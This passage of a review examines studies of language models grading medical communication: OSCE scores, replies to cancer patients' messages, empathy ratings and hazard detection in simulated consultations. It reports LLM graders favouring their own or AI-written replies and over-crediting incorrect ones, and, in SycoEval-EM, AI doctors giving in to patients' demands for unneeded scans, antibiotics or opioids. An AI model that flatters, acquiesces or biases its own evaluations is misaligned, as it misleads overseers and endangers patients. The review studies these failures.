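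Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that the model was relatively harsh on weaker students, although they say it was relatively generous. The model's total scores ranged from 77 to 100 and the faculty's from 84 to 99. The lower a student's average across the two scores, the further the faculty's score tended to exceed the model's. With a pass mark of 80, at least one student would have failed on the model's scores and none on the faculty's.

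A strict grader can still pass students who should fail. If the faculty and the model each failed a fifth of the class, and the scores followed a bell curve, the correlations in the table imply that the model would pass roughly two-thirds of the students the faculty failed on communication and somewhat over half of those they failed on information gathering. Grading at random would pass 80% of each group. These are rough estimates because the real scores bunch near the top.

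The students were less enthusiastic than PAL's users. The 63 who answered a survey rated the feedback 2.4 out of 5 for its value compared with that of human standardized patients.

### Whether something was said, and how

A checklist item usually records whether something happened, such as whether the student asked about allergies. Even on these items, models make more mistakes when the wording leaves room for interpretation. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and one physician grade transcripts of 12 encounters between medical students and standardized patients with chest pain. The rubric had 55 history elements, for information the student should obtain, and 19 presentation elements, for what the student should tell the patient about the assessment, the plan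 and next steps. The graders marked each element as present or absent.

The paper gives kappas and average scores, from which it is possible to estimate the two kinds of error:

| Elements and grader | Kappa with physician | Missing elements credited | Present elements overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, ChatGPT-4o | 0.89 | 4% | 5% |
| History, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.89 | 6% | 4% |
| Presentation, ChatGPT-4o | 0.62 | 33% | 8% |
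| Presentation, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 30% | 8% |

The models rarely credited students with history questions they had not asked, but they credited nearly a third of the explanations that the physician found missing. A remark such as "We'll run some tests" may or may not count as explaining a plan, and the models seem to have accepted such remarks more readily than the physician did. The physician found only about 70 presentation elements missing, all in one chest-pain case, and a second physician might have judged some of them differently.

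Nolan and Burke also report that the models' written feedback was accurate and useful. However, the reviewers were the same two models, a third model and one person. They were asked only to compare the two sets of feedback, and nobody counted the errors in either set.

Neither part of this rubric measures manner. An earlier study, *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025), came closer to doing so. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten recorded examination cases, using the Master Interview Rating Scale. The scale's 28 items, each scored from 1 to 5, include empathy, jargon and the pace of the interview. Experts had agreed on 174 ratings for the ten cases.

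The models gave the same score as the experts in 27% to 44% of ratings, depending on the model and prompt. Their scores were within one point of the experts' in 67% to 87% of ratings, and on the same side of a proficiency line between 2 and 3 in 75% to 88%. Agreement was higher when the researchers chose the best prompt for each item, but they chose the prompts on the same data they used to measure agreement, and they treat these results as an upper limit.

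Geathers and colleagues conclude that the models were good at identifying students who need support. The accuracy figures do not establish this because they do not report how many of the 174 ratings were below 3. A grader that gave everyone a 4 would be within one point of the experts' rating, and would correctly classify the student as proficient, whenever the experts gave a 3 or higher. If most students were proficient, it would do well on both measures without identifying any student who needed help.

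All four models did poorly on items such as acknowledging the impact of an illness and avoiding jargon. Gemini 1.5 Pro also used the videos to score pace and nonverbal behaviour. Its scores differed systematically from the experts', perhaps partly because the cameras often showed only one speaker at a time.

Some of the same researchers later built a practice tool, MedSimAI, and tested its grader on 104 examination transcripts. Zhang and colleagues report that the grader gave the exact score 32.5% of the time and a score within one point 64.1% of the time, so the larger test showed no improvement. By then, 410 learners had used the tool.

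Zhang and colleagues' review covers 21 studies of AI-simulated patients that produce a score. In one, GPT-4 judged whether students had covered 45 history topics and reached a kappa of 0.83 with a human rater, although agreement was below 0.6 on several rare or overlapping topics. In another, ICCs for history-taking ranged from 0.92 to 0.98. Agreement was less consistent when graders judged counselling. For pharmacy students, correlations with human raters ranged from −0.04 to 0.72 across the rubric's categories and were weaker where the grader had to infer more.

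The most worrying result for palliative care comes from a small study by Chiu and colleagues, in which 12 medical students broke bad news to a simulated patient with diabetes. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored them on SPIKES, a six-step protocol for such conversations. Faculty gave the students an average of 16.8 out of 30, while ChatGPT gave them an average of 27.9 with one prompt and 24.1 with another. The model is very old by current standards, but an error of that size would make a mediocre class look good.

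Automated graders sometimes judge manner well. In a study of 80 nursing students talking with simulated maternity patients, an automated grader's empathy scores agreed with educators' scores (ICC 0.81) almost as closely as the educators agreed with each other (0.82 to 0.88). The grader analysed the students' speech as well as their words, which may have helped.

Checklist scores can also be unreliable when the grader lacks the right information. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.41 between GPT-4o-mini and human examiners on 67 dialogues from 14 stations. The ICC rose to 0.85 on stations where the student talked to a patient and did not have to interpret documents. People also rated how natural, fluent and coherent 12 dialogues were. Their ratings barely agreed with each other (ICCs from −0.13 to 0.13), so the model's weak agreement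 with them is little evidence of how well it judges these qualities.

### Why severity matters for a pass mark

If a grader gives every student five points too many, the students stay in the same order, so a tutor can still see who most needs coaching. But if the pass mark doesn't change, some students who should have failed will pass.

How many results change depends on how many students are near the pass mark. Suppose 200 students take an examination with a pass mark of 60, and expert scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 8. The graders in this table rank the students exactly as the experts do:

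| Grader's scores compared with the experts' | Students who fail |
|---|---|
| The same | 21 |
| 12 points higher | 1 |
| 2 points higher | 13 |
| 5 points lower | 53 |

The 12-point shift in the example comes from a study by Qian and colleagues, reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, in which a model scored students' work on neurology cases about 12 percentage points higher than experts did. A 10-point correction improved the model's agreement with the experts. If a similar correction left scores two points too high, 8 of the 21 students who should have failed in the example would still pass.

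Failure rates in real examinations can depend just as much on where the standard is set. *A Comparison of the Checklist Scoring Systems, Global Rating Systems* reports that 7.2% of 319 students at a Saudi medical school failed on examiners' overall ratings. With a statistically derived pass mark of 74.4% on the checklists, 16.7% would have failed.

Newer models can be too strict. *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with educators on 40 Japanese transcripts from 20 junior doctors. On most of the six-point scales, a 5 means the doctor can work without direct supervision and a 4 means they need it. The educators' average score was 5.18, Gemini 3.0 Pro's was 4.09 and GPT-5.2 Thinking's was 3.68. If passing required a 5, the average doctor would pass when graded by the educators but fail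 when graded by either model.

The ICCs with the educators were only 0.22 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5.2. Adding a point or more to every score might not be enough, because the models may also have ranked the doctors differently. In an earlier study by the same group, GPT-4 gave students scores that were too high in several areas, including clinical reasoning. A school that corrects for one model's severity may therefore need a new correction when it changes models.

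Hirosawa and colleagues gave the models no scored examples. Gao and colleagues, who had refined their prompt on 45 older records, found a much smaller average difference, with faculty scores 1.3 points out of 100 higher than the model's. However, the size and direction of the difference varied by faculty member. One gave ten students a median score of 87.2, compared with the model's 91, while another gave ten different students a median of 92, compared with the model's 89. With a pass mark of 90, a typical student in the first group would fail under the faculty member's score and pass under the model's, and the reverse would be true for a typical student in the second.

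Large examinations reduce the effect of strict or lenient examiners by using many examiners. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed 313,593 station scores from a UK examination for doctors trained abroad. Differences between examiners explained 16% of the variation in scores, compared with 11% for differences between candidates. An examiner one standard deviation more lenient than average adds about 1 point out of 12 at a station. But each candidate normally takes 18 stations, and if a different examiner scores each one, strictness and leniency partly cancel out, so the typical effect on the candidate's average is only about 0.2 points.

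A single model grading all 18 stations would not have this advantage. If it were one point too generous at every station, every candidate's average would be one point too high. The error would at least affect all candidates equally, so the school could correct for it by setting the pass mark on the model's own scores.

One way to do this is borderline regression, a standard method for setting pass marks. Examiners score each student in detail and also give an overall grade, such as fail, borderline or good. Linear regression then predicts the detailed scores from the overall grades, and the pass mark is the predicted score for a borderline student. If the model gave the detailed scores and people gave the overall grades, a constant shift in the model's severity would move the pass mark by the same amount.

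The method does not correct for every difference in scoring. Homer (2023) found in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* that examiners also vary in how far apart they place good and poor performances, and a model may do so too. Weak agreement is also a problem because it flattens the line and moves the pass mark towards the class average. Suppose borderline students are 1.5 standard deviations below average on the human grades. If the model's scores matched those grades perfectly, about 7% of the class would fail. With a correlation of 0.28, as in the Peking communication scores, the pass mark would be only 0.42 standard deviations below average, and about a third would fail.

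## Cancer patients' messages: graders that prefer AI-written replies

A hospital can use one language model to draft replies to patients' messages and another to check the drafts. This is only safe if the grader treats AI-written and human replies alike. In a Mayo Clinic study of prostate cancer messages, model graders scored AI-written replies well above the care team's, while clinicians rated the care team's slightly higher.

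### The message study

Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, used 157 questions that 90 patients with non-metastatic prostate cancer had sent between 2022 and 2024, along with the care team's replies. They gave the same questions to a GPT-4 bot that could look up each patient's records. In an earlier report on the same messages, *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found that the most common topics were side effects, medicines and radiation treatment. Most of these messages are less grave than a serious-illness conversation, but a grader still has to judge both the content and the kindness of a reply.

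Three clinicians scored every reply from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy, without knowing who had written it. A fourth reviewed 41 replies on which the first three differed widely, and a fifth reviewed two more. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) then scored the replies with the same rubric, also blind. The models had the patients' records but no scored examples.

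Blinding hid the author's name but not the style. In one published pair, a patient reported that his urine stream shrank to a dribble after his first radiation treatment. The care team asked whether he felt he was emptying his bladder and promised a plan once he answered. The bot wrote a formal letter that gave tips on hydration and bladder training and suggested an over-the-counter drug for urinary discomfort. The clinicians gave the care team's reply 5 on every measure. They gave the bot's reply 5 for clarity but 2.3 for both completeness and correctness.

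The bot sometimes did better. When another patient asked whether to go back on a urinary drug after cataract surgery, the bot told him to resume it and explained how to take it, while the care team explained how he could wean himself off it. The clinicians gave the bot 4.7 for completeness and the care team 3.0.

### Scores by grader and criterion

The study's supplement, *Research through Evaluation (RtE) for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, gives the average marks. Each cell below shows the AI replies' mark first, then the care team's. The last column is the total for the four criteria.

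| Grader | Completeness | Correctness | Clarity | Empathy | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 4.48, 4.59 | 4.29, 4.59 | 4.81, 4.85 | 4.61, 4.49 | 18.19, 18.52 |
| GPT-4o | 3.89, 3.38 | 4.89, 4.72 | 4.82, 4.49 | 4.11, 3.24 | 17.71, 15.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.23, 2.78 | 4.23, 3.77 | 4.31, 3.81 | 3.28, 2.78 | 15.05, 13.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.51, 3.03 | 4.62, 4.25 | 4.34, 3.87 | 3.03, 2.42 | 15.50, 13.57 |
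| GPT-4, as printed | 3.99, 4.68 | 4.81, 4.96 | 4.88, 4.97 | 4.02, 4.84 | 17.70, 19.45 |

The GPT-4 row contradicts the article, which reports that GPT-4 gave its highest scores to the AI replies. The supplement probably swaps the two sets of averages. It lists an average of 4.84 for the care team's empathy, with a standard deviation of 1.23, but on a scale that stops at 5, scores with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.9. Switching the averages back makes all the printed standard deviations possible and brings the row into agreement with the article. GPT-4's average scores would then be 19.45 for the AI replies and 17.70 for the care team's.

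All three clinicians scored the care team's replies higher than the AI replies on completeness and correctness. Two scored the AI replies higher on empathy, by 0.11 and 0.25 points, and the third scored the two equally. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama gave the AI replies higher scores on every criterion.

These three models graded the care team's empathy most harshly. The clinicians gave it 4.49, compared with 3.24 from GPT-4o, 2.78 from Gemini and 2.42 from Llama. The models also scored the care team's completeness at least 1.2 points lower than the clinicians did. They scored the AI replies lower than the clinicians did on both criteria too, but by a smaller margin. A nurse who relied on Llama's feedback would conclude that her messages were rather cold, although her colleagues thought they were kind.

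Some models rated the correctness of the AI replies too generously. The clinicians gave these replies an average of 4.29, their lowest in the study, but Llama gave them 4.62 and GPT-4o 4.89. GPT-4o's average is so close to 5 that it must have given full marks to some replies that the clinicians faulted. The study set no pass mark, so a false approval rate can't be calculated, but this kind of error would let incorrect replies pass. The clinicians were also less willing to send the AI replies unedited, and more often judged them unusable or in need of major editing.

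It is unclear how well the clinicians agreed with each other. Hao and colleagues report much better agreement among clinicians (0.53 to 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement statistic) than among models (0.07 to 0.18). But the single-rater ICCs in the supplement are 0.04 to 0.22 for the clinicians and 0.21 to 0.26 for the models. The two statistics are usually close, as they were in an earlier round of the same study, and according to a note in the supplement, every alpha was below 0.667. The clinicians' high alphas may therefore be mistakes. Their ICCs are probably low partly because most replies scored near the top of the scale. The averages over 157 replies are still more trustworthy than the marks for any one message.

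### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score text from its own or similar models above human text of equal quality. Hao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 recognised and favoured its own writing, but their figures don't support this narrow version. If GPT-4 gave its own writing extra credit, it should have favoured the AI replies more than Gemini and Llama did. Even after correcting the apparent swap, it scored them 1.75 points out of 20 above the human replies, compared with 1.88 for GPT-4o, 1.91 for Gemini and 1.93 for Llama. GPT-4 had little room to score the AI replies higher, since it had already given them 19.45. Still, the results show a preference for AI replies shared by models from three companies, with no sign that GPT-4 had an extra preference for its own text.

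A better test needs replies from several models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

Answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model

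If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. When the models judged consultations with simulated patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Every grader ranks the same answers, so writing better ones does not give a model an advantage. However, a model that favors a certain drug will probably both recommend it and rank answers that recommend it higher. Part of the bias may therefore come from a consistent medical opinion, which the model would reward equally in someone else's answer.

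Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what models are grading. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models grade selections instead of written text, which removed style as a clue. Under blind grading, self-preference disappeared and a small opposite effect remained. When selections were labelled, the models gave higher scores to those labelled as their own, whoever had made them. In Ansari and colleagues' study, by contrast, revealing the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference.

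Hard questions can also make a model seem biased towards its own answers, because a model that gets a question wrong may be unable to recognise a better answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a model prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

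Breaking a grade into yes-or-no criteria does not reliably remove the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often graders over-credit models from their own family with how often they over-credit other models. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed rubrics, the ratio was 1.22 for a small Gemma model but 0.72 for Llama Maverick, which over-credited its own family less often than other models.

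### Length, warmth or better replies

Gemini and Llama did not write the replies they favoured in the message study, so a preference for their own writing cannot explain the result. Length can explain very little of it, because the AI replies averaged 135 words and the care team's averaged 132. Graders do sometimes give longer answers higher scores. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions.

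Warm phrasing is a more plausible explanation for the graders' preference. Hao and colleagues (2024) used software to score how positive the replies were, and the AI replies scored higher. Models also tend to express warmth in similar ways. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, and found that the models followed a common template built from moves such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing. A GPT-4 reply could therefore resemble what a Gemini grader would write, even if the grader cannot identify its author. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites related evidence that graders favour models that behave like them.

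The AI replies may also have been better in some respects. The clinicians agreed that they were slightly more empathetic. The models may also have been right to rate them as more complete, because the care team often answered only the most urgent question or asked the patient to phone. Under the rubric, a complete reply covers every concern, so a grader that applied it literally would mark such replies down, while a clinician would know that the phone call will cover the rest. But the clinicians' marks for correctness are evidence that the AI replies did not deserve their higher scores on that criterion.

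Hao and colleagues' design makes average length an unlikely explanation for the bot's higher marks. A general lean towards praise, like the one in PALLM, cannot explain them either, because it would raise the marks for both kinds of reply. But the design cannot separate the effects of warmth, familiar style and real differences in content, because the bot's replies differed from the care team's in all three. Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting each side's replies in the other's style without changing the advice. If the graders still gave higher marks to replies in the bot's style, they would be rewarding phrasing.

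### What patients prefer

No patients graded the replies in the message study, but they might have agreed with the models on empathy. In a 2026 study, 72.4% of people with cancer preferred an AI-written empathic statement to one from a palliative care physician, according to *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), an American organisation. The physicians and the AI worked from the same prompt and wrote to a standard length. The AI's language was more positive, which may explain the preference.

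The data appear to come from a Mayo Clinic trial with 202 participants, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists as *Patient Preferences in Empathetic Communication by AI vs Human Authorship*. A registry copy at Syfrah (2025) describes a brief survey in which each patient compares two short statements, and half the surveys identify which one came from AI. The researchers expected more patients to choose the human statement when they knew who wrote it. That would fit *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review that found people rate AI text as more empathic than human text, but rate any text lower if they believe it came from AI.

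Several other studies found a similar preference. *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) found that people with cancer rated chatbot replies as more empathetic than physicians'. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies, found a statistically significant advantage for AI in 13 of them. Across the studies it could pool, the average advantage was 0.87 of a standard deviation, or about two points on a ten-point scale. These studies used only written text and often relied on raters who were not the patients concerned.

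The preference also depends on the task. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. On general education questions, physicians and the chatbot had the same median empathy score, though physicians received more of the higher ratings. On medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot "not" or "slightly" trustworthy 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians.

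A short statement that patients like may also work badly in a conversation. In the Dutch recordings described earlier, oncologists often ended discussion of a patient's fear by being optimistic. If the woman who fears missing her daughter's wedding compared two replies on a survey, she might well prefer a hopeful paragraph to "You're frightened of missing it," but the survey would not measure which reply led her to talk about her fear.

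### Experts, crowdworkers and models on empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared ratings from experts, crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) and language models. They used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, 50 from each of four collections. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the study, answered 21 rating questions, each about the conversations in one collection. The crowdworkers rated the same conversations, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which received three expert-scored examples for each collection. The three models gave similar ratings, and the main results use Gemini's.

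The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and that median. As with SOPHIE's grader, comparing the model with a pooled rating slightly inflates its score. A fourth expert as consistent as the others would probably reach about 0.68 on the same comparison, so Gemini fell slightly short of an expert.

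| Question | Pairs of experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Validates emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Shows understanding of feelings (one general empathy question) | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
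| Dismisses emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are generally reliable where experts are. That holds for the top rows of the table, which cover things visible in the text, such as an open question or a piece of advice. The most important exception here is dismissing emotions, on which Gemini did much worse than the experts. A grader that misses dismissive replies will approve some of the responses that coaching most needs to correct. However, the kappa comes from only 50 conversations and doesn't show whether Gemini missed dismissive replies or flagged too many.

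The crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the cases where the experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker called it validating or understanding. One such reply began, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts faulted it for treating one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone.

People wrote all the supportive replies in this study, so it could not test for a preference for AI text. Its results are compatible with those of the message study because a grader can rank human replies much as experts do and still score AI replies too high when the two are mixed.

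### When experts and patients disagree

For one of the four collections, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six questions, these ratings agreed better with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). The researchers caution that the support seekers and the crowd may both have rated generously. But 0.11 is very low, so a grader could match experts closely and its scores could still be a poor guide to how a reply made its recipient feel.

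Suppose experts and patients disagree about 30 of 100 replies, and a grader agrees with the experts on all 100. By the patients' standard, it is wrong 30 times. If it were retrained to match the patients' ratings instead, it would be wrong 30 times by the experts' standard. A developer has to decide whose judgement counts, and the answer can differ by criterion. Patients know best whether they felt heard, but clinicians should set the standard for whether a drug is safe or a prognosis is too hopeful, because patients usually cannot tell. A reply that leaves out bad news the patient had asked for should not pass just because patients rate it highly.

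Matthew Groh, one of the study's authors, describes a related risk in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). A model can avoid a hard truth by telling someone, "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you." A similar reply earned credit for empathy in PALLM. The reassurance is kind when it is true, but a grader that checks only for validation would credit it even when it is false.

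### Fluent replies with missing content

*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a cardiology benchmark from Shanghai, suggests that a pleasant reply can leave out a lot. It tested seven models on 13 kinds of task, including a written reply to a patient who needs an explanation, a discussion of consent or advice about medicines. Cardiologists had listed the points that a good reply should contain. Each reply received two scores out of 100, one for the share of those points it covered and one for its overall quality.

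For communication, the overall quality score was 52.71 points higher than the coverage score, the largest gap in the benchmark. The published figures imply averages of roughly 88 for quality and 36 for coverage, if the two counted equally towards the combined score, as they seem to have done for emergency treatment. According to the benchmark paper, kind, coherent language may earn a high overall score even when a reply omits parts of informed consent, the alternatives, the warning signs or who is responsible for follow-up.

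The study did not test whether kindness caused the high scores. The gap for emergency treatment was almost as large, at 52.05 points, and warmth matters much less there, so fluent and plausible writing may be enough to score well. Some of the gap may also come from long lists of required points or from a scorer that failed to recognise a point when it was worded differently. No clinicians rated the replies' overall quality, so nobody knows how much too high the score of 88 was.

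Even so, a single overall grade would be a poor way to approve messages to seriously ill patients. A reply to the woman with lung cancer could say how much the wedding must mean to her and promise that the team will be with her throughout, without mentioning that she may not live until June or whom to call if she gets worse. Separate marks for content would make those omissions easier to catch, though in the message study GPT-4o marked correctness separately and still gave the AI replies 4.89 out of 5.

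## Graders that look for dangerous replies

A grader can also look for particular failures, such as a reply that could harm the patient, instead of marking how good the communication was. Three studies, all from medical fields outside palliative care, report both how well models agreed with clinicians overall and how they handled particular kinds of error. Two use simulated consultations and the third uses answers to examination questions. The best graders did about as well as clinicians overall in all three studies, but some of their errors would matter a great deal in conversations about dying.

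### Planted hazards

In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) describe a way to test AI agents that ask patients about their symptoms by phone, for example after cataract surgery. Using a method from safety engineering, they listed 17 things a patient might do in such a call, then 28 ways the agent should behave in response, and then 40 hazards, or ways that behaviour could go wrong. If a patient mentions an emergency symptom, the agent should recognise it and explain what to do. The hazards here include ignoring the symptom and falsely reassuring the patient. Other hazards are much milder, such as asking two questions at once.

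The grader, BehvJudge, is a language model that reads a transcript, the expected behaviours and the hazards, then decides whether any hazard occurred. According to its prompt, it "must err on the side of finding a hazard".

To test it, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 write 80 safe dialogues, one for each combination of ten specialties and eight kinds of patient behaviour. The model then rewrote each dialogue twice, inserting a hazard each time, which gave 160 hazardous dialogues. Ten clinicians each judged the 24 dialogues from one specialty, using the same criteria as the grader. Six models judged all 240 dialogues five times. The published rates imply roughly these counts per run:

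| Who judged | Hazardous dialogues missed (of 160) | Safe dialogues flagged (of 80) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 8 | 13 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 13 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 12 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 | 3 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 | 32 | 4 | 0.87 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 0.999, missing about one hazardous dialogue in 800 judgements. Its specificity, the share of safe dialogues it did not flag, was 0.84, the same as the clinicians'. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 had the same F1 score, but GPT-4.1 missed twice as many hazards and raised half as many false alarms.

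The F1 scores are high partly because two-thirds of the dialogues contained a hazard. A grader that flagged every dialogue would have an F1 of 0.80. If only 5 dialogues in 100 were hazardous, Gemini's error rates would produce about 15 false alarms for every 5 real hazards, and its F1 would fall to about 0.40.

Lim and colleagues conclude that Gemini outperformed the clinicians, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Gemini was right and the clinician wrong on 17 dialogues, compared with 9 where only the clinician was right. Ten of those 17 were in comparisons with just two clinicians. Against the other eight, Gemini alone was right 7 times and the clinicians alone 9 times.

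The researchers then used Gemini to grade five AI agents in 2,100 simulated dialogues. The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, passed 69% of its dialogues, and self-preference may have raised that figure. But if the grader still flagged 16% of safe dialogues, even a perfectly safe agent would have passed only 84%.

### Whether planted hazards are easier to find

Lim and colleagues describe BehvJudge as validated against clinicians' annotations, but they scored both BehvJudge and the clinicians against whether o1 had been told to insert a hazard. Some of those labels may be wrong. The published counts imply that the clinician and Gemini both flagged about four of the same "safe" dialogues, when chance alone would give about two. o1 may have written a hazard into some of those by accident.

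Planted hazards are probably easier to find than natural ones. The researchers told o1 which hazard to insert and roughly where, and BehvJudge had a list of hazards to look for. In a real consultation, a failure may build up over several turns or be missing from the list.

Evidence from other fields also suggests that graders do worse on real errors than on planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, found that every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had inserted. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested graders of AI-written clinical notes. Their best grader scored a note with a planted false statement below the correct version 94% of the time, counting ties as half. On a separate collection of errors labelled by physicians, the figure was 83%, but that task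 was also harder because the grader had no transcript to check the text against.

These results do not show how far BehvJudge's sensitivity would fall on real conversations. Lim and colleagues say future tests need real clinical dialogues and several clinicians per case.

### The label that the panel never used

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, studied whether AI doctors give in to patients who demand care they do not need. A model played a patient who spent ten exchanges pressing for a brain scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral infection or opioids for back pain. Nineteen models, including the one that played the patient, took turns as the doctor, in 1,425 conversations altogether. Three graders (GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then gave each conversation one of four labels, and the majority decided:

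- **Acquiesced:** the doctor agreed to the request.
- **Appropriate rejection:** the doctor refused, addressed the patient's concern and gave an explanation, an alternative or advice on when to seek help.
- **Inappropriate rejection:** the doctor refused dismissively or without adequate explanation.
- **Avoidance:** the doctor did not address the request directly or gave no clear guidance.

Two physicians independently labelled 95 of the conversations. On whether the doctor had given in, the panel's kappa was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. The physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.936. The published percentages and significance tests allow the full counts to be worked out:

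| Label | Physician A | Physician B | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiesced | 43 | 42 | 41 |
| Appropriate rejection | 47 | 42 | 53 |
| Inappropriate rejection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Physician A found avoidance in five conversations (5.3%) and physician B in ten (10.5%), while the panel found none. The two physicians did not fully agree on what counts as avoidance, but the figures imply that they both flagged at least three of the same conversations.

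The same figures imply that the panel labelled at least four of physician A's five avoidant conversations as appropriate rejections, because it never said that the doctor had given in when physician A disagreed, and it used "inappropriate rejection" only once. By similar reasoning, it did so for at least eight of physician B's ten. These are false approvals, because the panel credited the doctor with clear guidance that the physicians thought was missing.

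Gemini 2.5 Flash used the avoidance label for seven conversations, but the other two graders never used it, so they outvoted Gemini every time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that it does not affect their main finding about giving in. Their argument is fair, but the panel's rates of appropriate rejection are probably somewhat too high.

### Avoidance in talk about dying

A doctor who dodges a request for antibiotics in the emergency scenarios has at least not prescribed them, but dodging a patient's question about dying can be the main harm.

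Suppose the woman with lung cancer asks her oncologist directly, "Will I be at the wedding?" The oncologist replies, "Let's get you through this next cycle first. We'll be with you the whole way." The reply doesn't answer her question, and she may not ask again. But it is warm and contains nothing false, so a search for harmful statements would find nothing, and a grader with the panel's blind spot could well approve it.

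The grader also has to distinguish avoiding a question from waiting to answer it. If a patient says only that she is frightened, an oncologist who responds to her fear and leaves the prognosis for later is following the usual guidance. The same reply could be evasive if she had asked about her prognosis, so the grader must compare the reply with what the patient said.

Avoidance is partly a failure to say something, and language models seem worse at noticing omissions than incorrect statements. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a grader on pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. When a statement had been added or altered, the graders scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When a fact had been removed, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that an omission leaves the model with no text to examine.

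*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reports on medical scans. Graders found most of the false findings the researchers had planted, but undercounted missing findings when a report omitted more than one. Human reviewers may not find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of each.

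Some evidence points the other way. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which a medical model agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether answers to health questions had missing content. However, that figure is raw agreement, which could be high simply because few of the answers had anything missing. The graders in the notes study also worked without extended reasoning. When Fox and colleagues tried a Gemini model that did reason, one version did better but still caught only about a fifth of the notes with omissions. It wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of complete notes.

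A grader may catch an evasive reply more easily than a missing line in a note, because the transcript includes the patient's question and the grader can check whether an answer follows. Nobody appears to have tested this on conversations about dying.

### Declining to judge

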